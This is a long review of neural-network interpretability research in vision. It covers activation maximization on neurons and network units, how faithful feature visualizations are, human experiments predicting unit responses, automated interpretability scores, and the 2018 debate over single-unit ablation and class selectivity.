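Ponce and colleagues searched for effective images by trial and error. Xiao and Kreiman, who also worked on that experiment, describe the method in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (2019). A generator turns a batch of codes into images, the monkey views them, and the neuron's firing determines each image's score. A genetic algorithm then produces the next batch, mainly by recombining and slightly altering the highest-scoring codes. The resulting images drove neurons more strongly than a large set of natural images did.

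Recording time in an animal is short, so Xiao and Kreiman tested the method more thoroughly on network units. They treated each unit like a neuron, using only its activation. For one unit in the last layer of a variant of AlexNet, the method reached an activation of 72.4 after 500 batches of 20 images. The best of more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs reached only 40.6. For a unit that stands for loudspeakers, the best photograph shows a loudspeaker, while the synthetic image has some loudspeaker-like features but no realistic object. When the algorithm adjusted raw pixels instead of the generator's codes, it did poorly on all units except those in the early layers. The method's success thus depends on a generator that already contains a good deal of information about photographs.

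Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, used a network as a stand-in for the brain. They recorded from monkeys' V4, an area midway along the visual pathway, and predicted the activity at each site from activations inside the network. The model gave them a gradient for synthesizing images, which they then showed to the monkeys. The images pushed firing above naturally occurring levels. They could also raise activity at chosen sites largely independently of others, even where the sites responded to overlapping parts of the visual field, although the researchers say the control is not yet perfect. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses the recordings, gives a sense of the natural images used: 640 gray-scale pictures, each with a computer-rendered object on a random background. A larger or more varied set might have produced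 stronger natural responses.

This was a demanding test of the model, which had to make correct predictions about images quite unlike natural ones. But predicting what will drive a neuron does not explain what the neuron computes, and the model is itself a deep network whose workings need explaining. In an MIT news release of May 2019, which Neuroscience News republished as *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, one of the researchers called such models useful "whether you understand how the model works or not". The genetic algorithm is an even clearer example, because it can find a powerful stimulus without any account of the neuron. Both experiments measured firing rather than recognition, so they do not show how the rest of the brain uses the neurons' activity.

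A neuron's best image does not show which changes to that image would weaken the neuron's response. In a later study, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers synthesized the most exciting image for each neuron, along with varied images that kept its response high. As controls, they made random changes to the most exciting image that were smaller than the differences between it and the varied images. The neurons responded to these controls only 55% as strongly as to the varied images. A small change to the best image can therefore weaken a neuron's response more than a larger change of a different kind.

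The image that most activates a neuron also doesn't show what suppresses it. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that macaque neurons with graded responses have coherent least-activating images as well, such as a contrasting texture or a different combination of colors. Hesse and colleagues found something similar in networks. The images that strongly activate a neuron may also share no theme that people can name. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

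### The paths of synthetic and natural images

A synthetic image of a cat and a photograph of a cat may activate the "cat" unit for different reasons. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in Inception-V1 by comparing the activations that the two kinds of image produce in earlier layers. They chose units in the last layer because training assigns each one a known class.

They picked ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten visualizations for each, using the method of Olah and colleagues. Then, in every layer, they compared pairs of images: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph with a visualization of the same class. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation. For each image it ranks all the activations in a layer from lowest to highest, and it equals 1 if two images produce the same ranking and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. They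 rescaled the results as

$$s = \frac{r_{vis} - r_{different}}{r_{same} - r_{different}}$$

where r_vis is the average correlation between photographs and visualizations, and the other two terms are the averages for pairs of photographs. A score of 1 means that visualizations resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means that they resemble them no more than photographs of other classes do. For instance, if two cat photographs correlated at 0.40 in some layer, a cat and an airplane at 0.30, and a cat photograph and a cat visualization at 0.31, the score would be 0.1.

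The scores stayed near 0 over the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. In many of the earlier layers, visualizations of the "cat" unit were no more similar to cat photographs than pictures of flowers or pizzas were. Two other measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualization might differ from photographs in its edges and colors. But the visualizations also differed from photographs in layers where, according to Olah and colleagues, units respond to parts of objects. A faithful picture of what makes the network answer "cat" should activate the units for those parts.

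Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image would have scored poorly by repeating the comparisons between photographs with two other datasets, one of new photographs of the ImageNet classes and one containing only objects from outside those classes. In both datasets, photographs of the same class still produced much more similar activations than visualizations and photographs did, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore does not account for the result.

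Even with these controls, the test has a weakness, because it compares whole layers position by position. The largest layer compared has 802,816 activations, one for each unit at each position. Photographs of cats tend to share a layout and a kind of background. A visualization may repeat a cat's face across the picture and leave the background out, which is what Olah and colleagues want from it, and both differences lower the correlation. The result casts doubt on visualizations by showing that they put most of the network into an unusual state, but it does not show that the "cat" unit relies on different features in visualizations than in photographs. To show that, researchers would have to compare only the activations that contribute to the "cat" score.

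The comparison also covers only one network and one method, and Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks might give different results. Even a high score would not prove that a visualization is right. They imagine a unit that responds only to grass, in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a meadow would pass the test but still suggest the wrong label for the unit.

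Geirhos and colleagues also found that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations become misleading while its behavior on ordinary photographs barely changes.

### How little a maximum reveals

Better optimization cannot solve the whole problem, because even a perfect visualization would show only the extremes of a function. Geirhos and colleagues prove that the extremes alone reveal little about the rest of the function. They treat a unit as a function f that assigns each image an activation between 0 and 1. They then give an observer the exact images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both activation values, which is more than any real visualization provides. The observer has to use this information to predict f(x) for a new image x.

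Always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation gives an error of at most half the range. According to the theorem, no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any prediction rule and any function f, there is another function with the same two extreme images and values for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. By a second theorem, unless the function is constant, the observer can't be sure whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

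An adapted version of the functions in their proof makes the point. Suppose an image has only one pixel, with a brightness between 0 and 1, and two units respond to it as follows:

| Brightness | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |

Both units respond most to a white pixel and least to a black one, so their visualizations are identical. But a medium gray pixel barely activates A and strongly activates B. If we guess the same response to gray for both units, the guess is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them. Moving the two responses to gray closer to 0 and 1 brings this minimum error as close to 0.5 as we like. Both units are ordinary, since each unit's response rises steadily with brightness and a network with a single bend in its response can produce either curve.

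Extra knowledge about the function helps surprisingly little:

| What the observer knows about the function | What the extremes guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No better than guessing the midpoint |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimize its error | No better than guessing the midpoint |
| It consists of straight pieces, or it only ever rises or only ever falls | No better than guessing the midpoint |
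| It is convex, so it never curves downward | At best, an error of a quarter of the range |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | Whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, but only if the rate is low |
| It is a straight-line function of several inputs | Nothing in general, though some cases are fully predictable |
| It is a straight-line function of one input, or it is constant | Exact prediction |

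These are worst-case results, and Geirhos and colleagues leave as an open problem how often training produces units with misleading visualizations. The theorem also counts the largest error on any possible image, including images that no camera would take. Real observers know more than the observer in the theorem, because they know what kind of photographs the network was trained on and what it learned to do. People can therefore predict activations from visualizations better than chance without contradicting the theorem.

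The theorem still rules out the common inference that, if a unit's synthesized image alone shows a dog, dogs account for the unit's responses in general. Geirhos and colleagues note that the same argument applies to top-activating photographs, because two units can share the ten images that activate them most strongly and respond differently to the rest.

### Visualizations as hypotheses

Researchers can reply that a visualization only has to suggest a hypothesis, which other tests then check. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree. They recommend visualizations for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and they advise combining them with images from the dataset.

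Olah and colleagues describe a case where a diversity term improved a guess about what activates a unit. The first synthetic image for the unit showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which made fur a better guess. Photographs from the dataset broadly supported that guess, though they also included a spoon whose color and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

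Even a correct hypothesis of this kind describes only what a unit responds to. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* concedes that the 2017 pictures did not show how neurons connect to what the network does in practice. For this reason, later work on units that respond to curves combined synthetic images with several other kinds of evidence. The reply also assumes that synthetic images suggest better hypotheses than ordinary photographs, which are easier to obtain. Experiments with people can test that assumption.

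Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, say that current methods often produce unrecognizable images with repetitive patterns. They match the distribution of features in the synthetic image to a target distribution, rather than relying on maximization alone, and report more understandable pictures across modern network designs. Such pictures make hypotheses easier to form, but they do not answer the objection about paths, since a realistic picture can still activate a unit through an unusual path. Geirhos and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a new method to test it with their comparison of activations. A high score would be weaker evidence for a method that pulls the image's internal activations toward those of photographs, because the method itself would produce some of the similarity being measured.

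Geirhos and colleagues propose changing the networks instead. If a network's structure guaranteed that its units were simple functions, such as ones that are close to linear or change slowly, its visualizations would reveal more. Training a network to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input is one way to make its units change more slowly. In a ResNet-50 trained this way, they found that photographs and visualizations produced more similar ranges of activation than in an ordinary ResNet-50, and a few units responded slightly more to a photograph than to a visualization.

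Geirhos and colleagues also looked for evidence that people understand simpler units better. For 84 units in Inception-V1, they started from top-activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction as they optimized the image. Units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps tended to be easier for people to interpret. The rank correlation between the angle of change and interpretability scores from an earlier experiment was −0.36, and it weakened when they included later steps. A second measure, how far the whole optimization path deviated from a straight line, had almost no correlation with the scores (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary and suggest training networks to be more linear to see whether people then understand the units better.

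## Testing whether people can predict a unit from its images

If a set of images explains what a unit responds to, a person who has studied them should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new image. Experimenters can measure how accurate these predictions are. Like the methods described so far, this test concerns only the unit's activation, not what later layers do with it.

### Synthetic images against photographs

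Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on units in a network's intermediate layers. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a unit in Inception-V1 and nine that activate it least. They also saw two new photographs, the query images, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and had to pick the one that activates the unit strongly. Guessing would score 50%. The reference images were either feature visualizations, made with Olah and colleagues' method, or photographs from ImageNet.

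In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 units. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images and in 92% with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Without reference images, they were close to chance. Synthetic images therefore help people predict how a unit responds to ordinary photographs, but they help less than photographs that anyone with the dataset can look up.

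In a second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 units, accuracy was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. The 13 participants with no expertise did about as well as the 10 experts. Accuracy fell to about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs when participants saw only one reference image per unit, as in many publications. Participants did not do significantly better on units hand-picked for clarity, though the researchers had worried that published visualizations might come from unusually clear units.

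Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references when the query images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to understand how units behave on natural images. That is reasonable, but it lets participants succeed by matching whole pictures. If a unit's top-activating images all show a bird on a branch, a participant will choose the query image with a bird on a branch, and will be right without knowing whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. A synthetic image of only the bird would show more clearly what activates the unit, but that extra information would not improve participants' scores on this task.

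### Covering part of the image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit's activation can predict how it changes when part of the image is covered. They therefore took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. They placed the square where it left the activation lowest in one copy and highest in the other. Participants had to say which copy activates the unit more, so chance was again 50%.

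The experiment covered 18 units from nine layers of Inception-V1. There were five conditions, each with 50 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both kinds, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Participants scored higher with any kind of reference image than with none, and the differences among the kinds were not significant. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the other participants, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

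Without references, people could get 60% right by guessing what usually matters in a photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried some simple rules that ignore the unit. Choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied part of the image. People who saw synthetic images scored seven points higher than people without references and about four points higher than either rule.

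This is evidence against the claim that synthetic images give people a special insight into causes, though the task is not an ideal test. Each trial compares the most important region of a photograph with the least important one, which will often be background, so people rarely have to distinguish the effect of the bird from that of the branch. The square also covers about a sixth of the 224-pixel-wide image and can hide both at once. A more direct test would compare a copy of the photograph with only the bird hidden to one with only the branch hidden.

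### Larger networks and less extreme images

Both experiments used a single network from 2014. Larger networks might have clearer units, because when there are more units, fewer of them have to respond to several things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using the task of Borowski and colleagues. They compared nine networks, including two vision transformers, that ranged from Inception-V1 with 6.8 million adjustable numbers to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 30 of them judged each of 767 randomly chosen units.

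With photographs as references, participants scored around 80% for every network. They scored no higher for any of the newer networks than for Inception-V1, and slightly lower for ConvNeXt-B and the ordinary vision transformer. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but people did not predict the units of more accurate networks any better. Synthetic images again helped less than photographs. They helped significantly more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist misleading changes to its input than for an ordinary ResNet-50. Earlier work had also found that such training improves feature visualizations.

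The 80% score depends on using the most extreme images in the dataset as query images. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with the same reference images but took the query images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of a unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, where it was close to chance with synthetic references. Units that were easy in the original task were not always easy in this one.

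This result is relevant to whether dogs explain a "dog" unit's responses in general. An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than 99% of images do, yet people who had studied the images that activate the unit most had trouble recognizing it as a strongly activating image, so they understood the unit's responses over only a small part of its range.

The harder task might be unfair if the top images formed a separate cluster with its own kind of content. The researchers found that the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly, so they expected the less extreme images to reflect the same behavior. A smooth distribution does not guarantee this, because a unit could respond most to dogs and a little less to carpets without any gap between the two. Even then, the drop in accuracy would be a correct finding, because the unit's top images would fail to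 explain its other responses.

### Correct answers from uninformative images

Participants in these experiments also saw the images that activate a unit least, and some in the first study said they relied on these images. If these images all show corn, a participant can reject the query image with corn without working out what the unit responds to.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this helps. They replaced the top-activating reference images with images from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000), which should reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants still answered correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, both significantly above 50%.

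The two baselines differ enough to change which network ranks higher. In the 2023 experiment, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its new baseline and ResNet-50 is only 23 above its own. Neither ranking deserves much confidence. Subtracting the baseline also discounts success by elimination, even though knowing what fails to activate a unit can be real knowledge about it, as the work of Hesse and colleagues on suppression shows.

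Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that participants can't solve by elimination. In the "where" task, participants click on the part of a new image that they think activates the component. In the "what" task, they describe in their own words what it responds to. The researchers tested directions instead of single units, because single units are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. They found the directions with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of directions at a time. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps showing which parts of each photograph activate the direction.

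The analysis covers six vision transformers and about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Two of the transformers learned from human labels, two (DINOv2 and DINOv3) from images alone, and two (CLIP and SigLIP) from images paired with text. A click scores 50 if it lands on a spot with average activation and 100 if it lands on the strongest spot. For the "what" task, a separate model rates how well the description fits the top-activating images, and a description of an unrelated direction would score about 0.19.

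| Network | Where | What | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labels (smaller) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 3.68 |

All four newer models scored below the label-trained network of the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2, where their clicks were least accurate, so confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has understood.

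Networks whose directions respond to small, well-defined regions did better on both tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for the "where" score. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a network performs, but six networks are too few to show this. For example, they report a correlation of −0.77 between the "what" score and accuracy at outlining objects as non-significant.

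The earlier studies picked most of their units at random. For each of 559 images, Colin and colleagues instead chose the three directions that contributed most to a classifier's answer, as estimated from gradients. This ties the test more closely to the network's output, but someone could still locate the "dog's ear" direction in every photograph without knowing whether it raises the score for "beagle" or lowers the score for "cat".

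### Replacing the participants with a similarity model

Experiments with people are expensive. The comparison of nine networks cost at least $12,000 and covered only a small sample of their units. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel therefore replaced the people in Borowski and colleagues' task with a program. The program uses DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two images look to people.

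Let E⁺ be the reference images that strongly activate a unit and E⁻ those that activate it least. For a query image q, the program averages its similarity to all the images in each set, which gives s(q, E⁺) and s(q, E⁻). The difference between them measures how much more q resembles the strongly activating images:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-)$$

The program computes this for the query image that strongly activates the unit, q⁺, and for the one that does not, q⁻. It then turns the gap between the two into a probability of choosing correctly:

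$$p = \sigma\left(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\right)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets how quickly the probability rises. Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating images and 0.3 to the others, while q⁻ has 0.2 and 0.4. The differences are 0.3 and −0.2, and the gap is 0.5. With α = 6, the probability is σ(3), or about 0.95. If both query images resembled the two sets equally, the probability would be 0.5. The machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 trials for the same unit.

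Zimmermann and colleagues checked the score against the human answers from the 2023 experiment. They had used 5% of the units in that experiment to set α, the only number they fitted. The correlation was 0.98 for network averages and 0.80 for individual units. With about 30 answers per unit, chance variation in the human data would limit even a perfect score to a correlation of about 0.82.

They then used the score to predict how well people would do on units that nobody had tested. From these units in Inception-V1 and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the high-scoring units, worst on the low-scoring ones and in between on randomly chosen units. This result is stronger evidence for the score than its correlation with existing data.

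The program made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks that classify images more accurately tended to have lower scores. The earlier comparison using photographs had included only nine networks, too few to establish this trend. Colin and colleagues attribute the differences between networks mainly to a minority of units with very low scores.

The validation shows that the score predicts how well people do at this task, so the score shares the task's dependence on extreme images and on elimination. DreamSim compares whole pictures and uses no information about the unit beyond the reference images, yet it predicts which units people find easy almost as well as the data allow. The original experiments may therefore have measured, in large part, how much a unit's top-activating images resemble one another and differ from its least-activating ones.

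### From predictable units to hidden variables

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, use the score for a more ambitious purpose. They ask when training a network to classify will make it recover the hidden variables behind its images, such as an object's size or shape. They write these variables as a list of numbers z and assume that the probability of each label depends on weighted sums of them. They then prove that, if a layer has enough units, a network with the lowest possible error must represent the relevant variables as

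$$h(z) = Az$$

apart from a remainder that the classifier ignores. Each row of A belongs to one unit and generally mixes several variables, so the unit is polysemantic even though the layer as a whole loses nothing relevant. With too few units, the best network generally has to distort the variables.

A further theorem gives conditions under which every unit represents exactly one variable. The layer must have as many units as variables, neither the variables nor the activations can be negative, and among equally accurate solutions the network must use the one with the smallest activations. These conditions are strict, and training may not find the solution even when they hold. In simulations with five variables, only 3 of 10 networks came close to one variable per unit within a million training steps. All 10 did when the researchers added a penalty on large weights.

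The theory implies that if two networks have recovered the same variables, a unit that represents a single variable in one should have a close match in the other. Zhou and Klindt tested this on VGG-19, ResNet-50, a vision transformer and DINOv2, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Nobody knows the true variables behind photographs, so they used the machine interpretability score as a stand-in for how cleanly a unit represents one variable. For each unit, they found the highest correlation between its activations and those of any unit in the other network. In all 12 comparisons between pairs of networks, counting each direction separately, units with higher scores tended to have closer matches.

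The result fits the theory but also fits other explanations. A unit whose top-activating images look alike may still mix several variables that tend to occur together, such as fur and four legs. Such a unit would score well, and another network trained on similar photographs could easily contain a matching unit.

The evidence from monkeys is much weaker. Zhou and Klindt applied the same analysis to existing recordings of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques (110 neurons in one and 58 in the other), using 3,200 images. The correlation between a neuron's score and the strength of its best match in the other animal was 0.158 in one direction (p = 0.099) and 0.135 in the other (p = 0.31). Neither correlation is statistically significant, and the larger one accounts for about 2.5% of the variation. Noise is a simpler explanation for even this small effect, because a noisy recording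 would make a neuron's top-activating images look less alike and weaken its correlation with every neuron in the other animal.

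## Removing one unit at a time

The methods so far examine what a unit responds to, whereas ablation tests whether the network needs it. In 2018, two groups ablated units in image classifiers and disagreed about whether selective units deserve special attention. One group averaged the damage over all classes, and the other also measured it for each class.

### Selectivity and overall damage

Morcos and colleagues tested a simple network without convolutions trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten categories), and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They held one unit at a time at zero and measured how much this raised the loss, the error measure that training reduces, averaged over all test images. They then compared the increase in loss with the unit's class selectivity.

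Removing more selective units did not generally do more damage. On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, and for many highly selective units, removal had almost no effect. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing others. On ImageNet, selective units were no more important than the rest.

Selectivity rises with depth in these networks, while the damage from removing a unit falls. Analyzing units from different layers together can therefore produce a negative correlation between selectivity and damage, even if the two are unrelated within every layer. Morcos and colleagues checked this by analyzing each layer separately. On CIFAR-10, they found that most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and they found no relationship in the later ones.

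The result for early layers makes sense given what their units detect. A unit that responds to horizontal edges helps the network recognize almost everything, so its class selectivity is low, but removing it affects every class. A unit that responds to patches of blue might be more selective, because blue is common in pictures of airplanes and ships, but fewer classes depend on it.

Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, told a general audience that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons with confusing responses. In the research paper, Morcos and colleagues went further, suggesting that highly selective units may harm performance and that studying such units, or the images that activate them most, "may be misleading". They noted that they had measured only class selectivity, so their conclusion might not apply to selectivity for features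 such as edges or textures. They claimed that class selectivity is a poor way to find the important units, not that all units are equally important.

Their experiment is a reason not to treat a few clear units as representative of how the whole network works. It does not test whether feature visualizations describe units correctly, because a synthetic image can be accurate about a unit even if removing that unit hardly affects the network.

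### Damage to individual classes

A few months later, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, defended the study of selective units. Three of its four authors had helped develop network dissection. The team trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They then removed one unit at a time and recorded the change in accuracy, both overall and for every class.

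The main example is a unit in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places. The images that activate it most show beds. Removing it lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, which alone would make the unit seem unimportant.

The two results are compatible because each class has the same number of test images and counts for only 1/365 of the overall accuracy:

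$$\frac{23}{365} \approx 0.06 \text{ points} \qquad\qquad \frac{15}{365} \approx 0.04 \text{ points}$$

The overall drop of 0.2 points is a net loss of 0.2 × 365 = 73 points summed over all classes. "Youth hostel" and "bedroom" account for 38 of those points, so the other 363 classes lose an average of about a tenth of a point each. This average is approximate because the overall accuracy is rounded.

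Removing other units had similar effects. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls cut accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and also lowered accuracy on "fountain" and "hot spring". In a network trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responds to signs on a white background lowered accuracy on "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". Pictures of all three often include lettering, but the objects themselves have little in common, so a class name would describe the unit poorly.

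Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that, for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the Places network, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Yet no single removal in the layers they plotted changed overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Removing more selective units tended to cause a larger drop in the most damaged class but a smaller drop in overall accuracy. Morcos and colleagues had already found the same relationship for overall accuracy.

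Averaging accuracy across classes can hide more damage when there are more classes. If removing a unit made the network misclassify every image of one class, it would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. On MNIST, which has ten, it could lower accuracy by about 10 points, a noticeable drop. Averaging is therefore a good explanation for the ImageNet result but a weaker one for MNIST, where removing many selective units had almost no effect on accuracy. Redundancy is more likely there, since the MNIST network had layers of up to 2,048 units for only ten digits.

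### How much of the largest drop is chance

For each unit, Zhou, Sun and colleagues reported the class with the largest drop. With 365 classes, some class will show a sizable drop even if the unit has no particular connection with any of them.

Places has 200 test images per class. Suppose that removing a unit changes whether the network is right on 10% of them, at random, and that gains and losses are equally likely. For each class, 20 images change on average, and the standard deviation of the change in accuracy is

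$$\frac{\sqrt{200 \times 0.10}}{200} \approx 2.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

The average change is zero, but the largest drop among the 365 classes is typically about 2.9 standard deviations, or 6.6 points. An experimenter who looks only at the most damaged class would therefore find an apparent specialty for every unit. On ImageNet, which has only 50 test images for each of its 1,000 classes, the largest drop under the same assumptions is typically 14 or 15 points.

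The bed unit passes this test easily. A drop of 23 points is about ten standard deviations, and even the 15-point drop for "bedroom" is more than six. The broader claim also holds up fairly well. If removing a unit changed the result on 10% of test images, very few units would exceed 10 points by chance. At 2%, the largest drop expected by chance would be about 3 points. For half of the units to exceed 10 points by chance, the result would have to change on about a quarter of all test images, which seems unlikely when overall accuracy moves by less than a point.

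Each drop is still probably overstated, because choosing the largest of many measurements favors classes whose accuracy also fell by chance. A measured drop of 11 points may reflect a true drop of 8. Researchers could avoid this by finding the most damaged class on half of the test images and measuring its drop on the other half.

### Random directions as a control

The random calculation assumes that images change independently, but they may not. Youth hostels look much like other bedrooms, so any small disturbance inside the network might push many of them into another class at once. A large drop could then occur even if the removed unit has no special role in recognizing youth hostels.

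Zhou, Sun and colleagues addressed this by removing random directions from the same layer. They applied a random rotation to the layer's activations, which replaces the units with an equal number of new directions, each a random mixture of all the units. Rotating back restores the original activations, so the rotation alone does not change the network's answers. To remove a direction, they set its value to zero before rotating back. If x is the list of activations and r is the direction, scaled to length 1, the result is

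$$x' = x - (r \cdot x)\, r$$

When r has a weight of 1 for one unit and 0 for all others, the lesion is ordinary ablation of that unit. When r mixes units, the lesion can also change units that had not responded. For example, if two units have activations of 5 and 0 and r is (0.6, 0.8), then r · x is 3. The lesion subtracts 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 from the first activation and 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 from the second, leaving 3.2 and −2.4.

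In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, removing units caused larger drops in the most damaged class than removing random directions did. Removing units also caused more overall damage, but the difference was tiny.

Removing random directions is a good control for fragile classes, because a class that any disturbance can damage should suffer from that too. It also partly answers the objection about chance, because the researchers took the largest drop in both conditions. Chance inflated both drops and would not by itself make the drop larger for units.

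However, the control does not ensure that both kinds of lesion change the result on the same number of images. For any list of activations, the squared amounts removed add up to the same total over all units as over all rotated directions, so the average lesion is equally large by this measure. But some units have much stronger activations than others, and removing a strong one may change the result on more images than removing a random mixture, which would also produce a larger drop by chance. The comparison therefore supports the claim that classes depend more on units than on random directions, but it does not show how much of a particular unit's 10-point drop is due to chance.

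The control also doesn't show that units are the best directions for explaining the network, only that they are better than random ones. Suppose the network stores "bed" in a combination of six units. Removing that combination might impair the network's recognition of bedrooms more than removing any single unit, but a random rotation would almost never produce that combination, so the control would probably miss it.

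### Predicting which class will suffer

If a unit's most damaged class were only a matter of luck, nothing about the unit could predict it. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested this with five copies of AlexNet that they had trained on Places from different random starting points. They took the units in the last convolutional layer of three copies and fitted a simple classifier to predict the most damaged class. They then tried it on the units of the other two copies. They used three kinds of information about a unit, one at a time:

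| Information about the unit | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Its match with each concept in network dissection | 38.7% |
| Its correlation with the network's predicted probability for each class | 38.3% |
| Its selectivity for each class | 38.1% |
| All three predictions averaged | 39.1% |

This AlexNet layer has 256 units, or 512 across the two test networks. The averaged predictions were right for 200 units and the separate ones for 195 to 198, so the three kinds of information were about equally useful for prediction.

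A uniformly random guess among 365 classes would be right 0.3% of the time. A fairer baseline would be to always guess the class that is damaged most often, since removing different units may damage the same fragile classes, but the researchers do not report that baseline. Still, fragile classes alone probably do not explain a result as high as 39%. This result is better evidence than the rotation control that a unit's responses are related to what its removal damages.

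The prediction was also wrong for 61% of units. Some of these errors may be near misses, such as "bedroom" instead of "youth hostel", which the score counts as complete failures. Other units may have a different role than their responses suggest. *Selectivity considered harmful* notes that the class a lesion damages is not always the class the unit is selective for. To test the claim that a network uses a unit to recognize dogs, a researcher should name "dog" before the lesion and measure the drop for that class, instead of looking afterward for the class with the largest drop.

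### What both groups accept

The two groups' measurements are more consistent than their conclusions. Both groups accept that removing one unit from a large network usually has little effect on overall accuracy, and that a unit's class selectivity is a poor predictor of this effect. Zhou, Sun and colleagues say that their results are compatible with the earlier ones.

Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had co-written the original paper, also accepted the main point of the reply. They wrote in November 2018 that some highly selective units are critical for individual classes, while many others are unimportant. They reported a correlation of about −0.22 between a unit's selectivity and the change in accuracy on the most damaged class, meaning that accuracy tended to fall further when the removed unit was more selective. They call this correlation significant but relatively weak. It accounts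 for about 5% of the variation, so selectivity alone is a poor predictor of how much the network's accuracy on some class depends on a given unit.

The remaining disagreement is mainly about what makes a unit important. If the goal is to shrink a network without losing accuracy, the overall effect matters most and the bed unit can be removed, but a loss of 15 points on bedrooms is a useful clue for someone who wants to know how the network recognizes them. Neither measure establishes the unit's causal role, since the bed unit might respond to pillows rather than beds.

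Both studies are also limited because researchers removed units only after training, a point *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) stresses. A network that never had a bed unit might recognize bedrooms just as well by other means.

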